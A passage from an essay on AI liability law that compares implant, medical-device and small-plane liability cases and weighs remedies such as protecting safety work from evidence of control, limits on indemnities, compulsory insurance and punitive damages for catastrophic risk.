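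Galasso and Luo's explanation is that a supplier can't profitably sell a material if the expected cost of lawsuits exceeds the most that customers would pay for it. They think the same could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones that may go bankrupt after an accident. A model developer facing lawsuits over hospital agents might stop serving hospitals instead of making its model safer.

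The comparison has limits. Patents measure invention rather than safety, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have injured people. DuPont could also do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas a model's developer can strongly influence how an agent behaves.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Copying this exemption for AI would be risky. Unlike Section 230, which protected companies that intervened, the implant law protected companies that stayed out, so a model developer with a similar exemption would have a reason not to help a hospital test its agent.

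Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, later studied lawsuits against the device makers, following 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Its applications in other categories showed no similar drop, its patenting didn't slow, and applications in the affected category recovered after the litigation ended.

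The firms also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, and the devices they introduced then and afterwards had fewer reported deaths and injuries. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so the fall in injuries is only suggestive. But the overall pattern is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes liability will lead to more alignment work. The main concern is that an AI developer might postpone an urgent fix because claimants could use it against the developer in court. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that device firms had this worry about redesigns.

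In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used that age limit to test whether owners become more careful when they can no longer sue the maker. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, largely because people flew somewhat less and changed how they flew, according to a passage in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

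This suggests that making developers pay for everything could make deployers careless, but it doesn't show that releasing developers from liability would make AI agents safer overall. The manufacturers had built those planes decades earlier, so the study couldn't measure what they would otherwise have done to improve them. But an AI developer can often improve an agent that its customers already use.

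### Protecting safety work

Congress could do for alignment work what section 230 did for moderation, and prevent courts from treating a safety measure as proof of control. The main objection is that courts, beginning with *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), read section 230 so broadly that a law meant to encourage moderation protected services that ignored complaints or didn't moderate at all. Haykel discusses a version for AI in which developers would get immunity in return for outside audits and disclosures. But if an audited agent still injured someone, the victim might get no compensation.

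A narrower law would avoid much of this problem by barring claimants from using a developer's monitoring of an agent as evidence of control, while still letting them argue that the monitoring was careless. Courts would then have to decide what counts as a safety measure, and developers would have a reason to apply the label broadly. A filter that steers users away from fraudulent hotels is a safety measure, but one that steers them away from hotels that don't pay the developer a commission is not, even if the developer calls it one.

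Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety measure that the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. But the claimant can use it to prove that the defendant had control, if the defendant disputes this. So if a developer argues that the deployer controlled the agent, the claimant may be able to use an update the developer made after the injury as evidence that the developer had control.

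The rule is also a poor fit for software that changes every few weeks. If a developer fixes a flaw in March, someone injured in February can't use the fix to prove negligence, but someone injured in April because the fix didn't fully work can use it to show that the developer knew about the danger. The rule also varies by state. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, does not apply its version to strict product liability.

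Legislators could also create duties that companies can't contract away. The EU already prevents manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people, and Congress could go further by restricting the indemnities that developers demand from their customers. This would make it harder for a developer to keep control of its model while its customers pay for the model's mistakes. The main objection is that the developer might raise prices or refuse risky customers, as DuPont did. A large bank that understands the risk might also prefer to bear the losses in exchange for a cheaper agent. That is a good reason to apply such limits mainly to contracts with consumers and small businesses.

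Compulsory insurance would help victims of companies that can't pay. But it depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover, and many are now asking regulators for permission to exclude it. If nobody offered a suitable policy, requiring one would effectively ban the agent. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay victims without making them prove who was to blame. The United States has such a fund for people injured by vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose. An equivalent for AI could work without private insurers, but a flat tax would charge careful and careless developers the same.

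Ordinary insurance would not cover a catastrophe that cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for AI agents' acts, has proposed punitive damages for such risks. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of harm, and each such accident carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster. That risk has an expected cost of $100 million per accident. A court would add this amount to the $10 million, so the developer would have to account for the larger risk while it could still pay.

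This is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at disasters that would bankrupt the developer. The main objection is that the award depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which no court can estimate with any confidence. If the true chance were one in a million, the extra damages should be $100,000. American states also generally reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which they do in this example. Finally, the proposal works only after a smaller accident, and it gives a developer that has had one a strong reason to hide how much worse it could have been.
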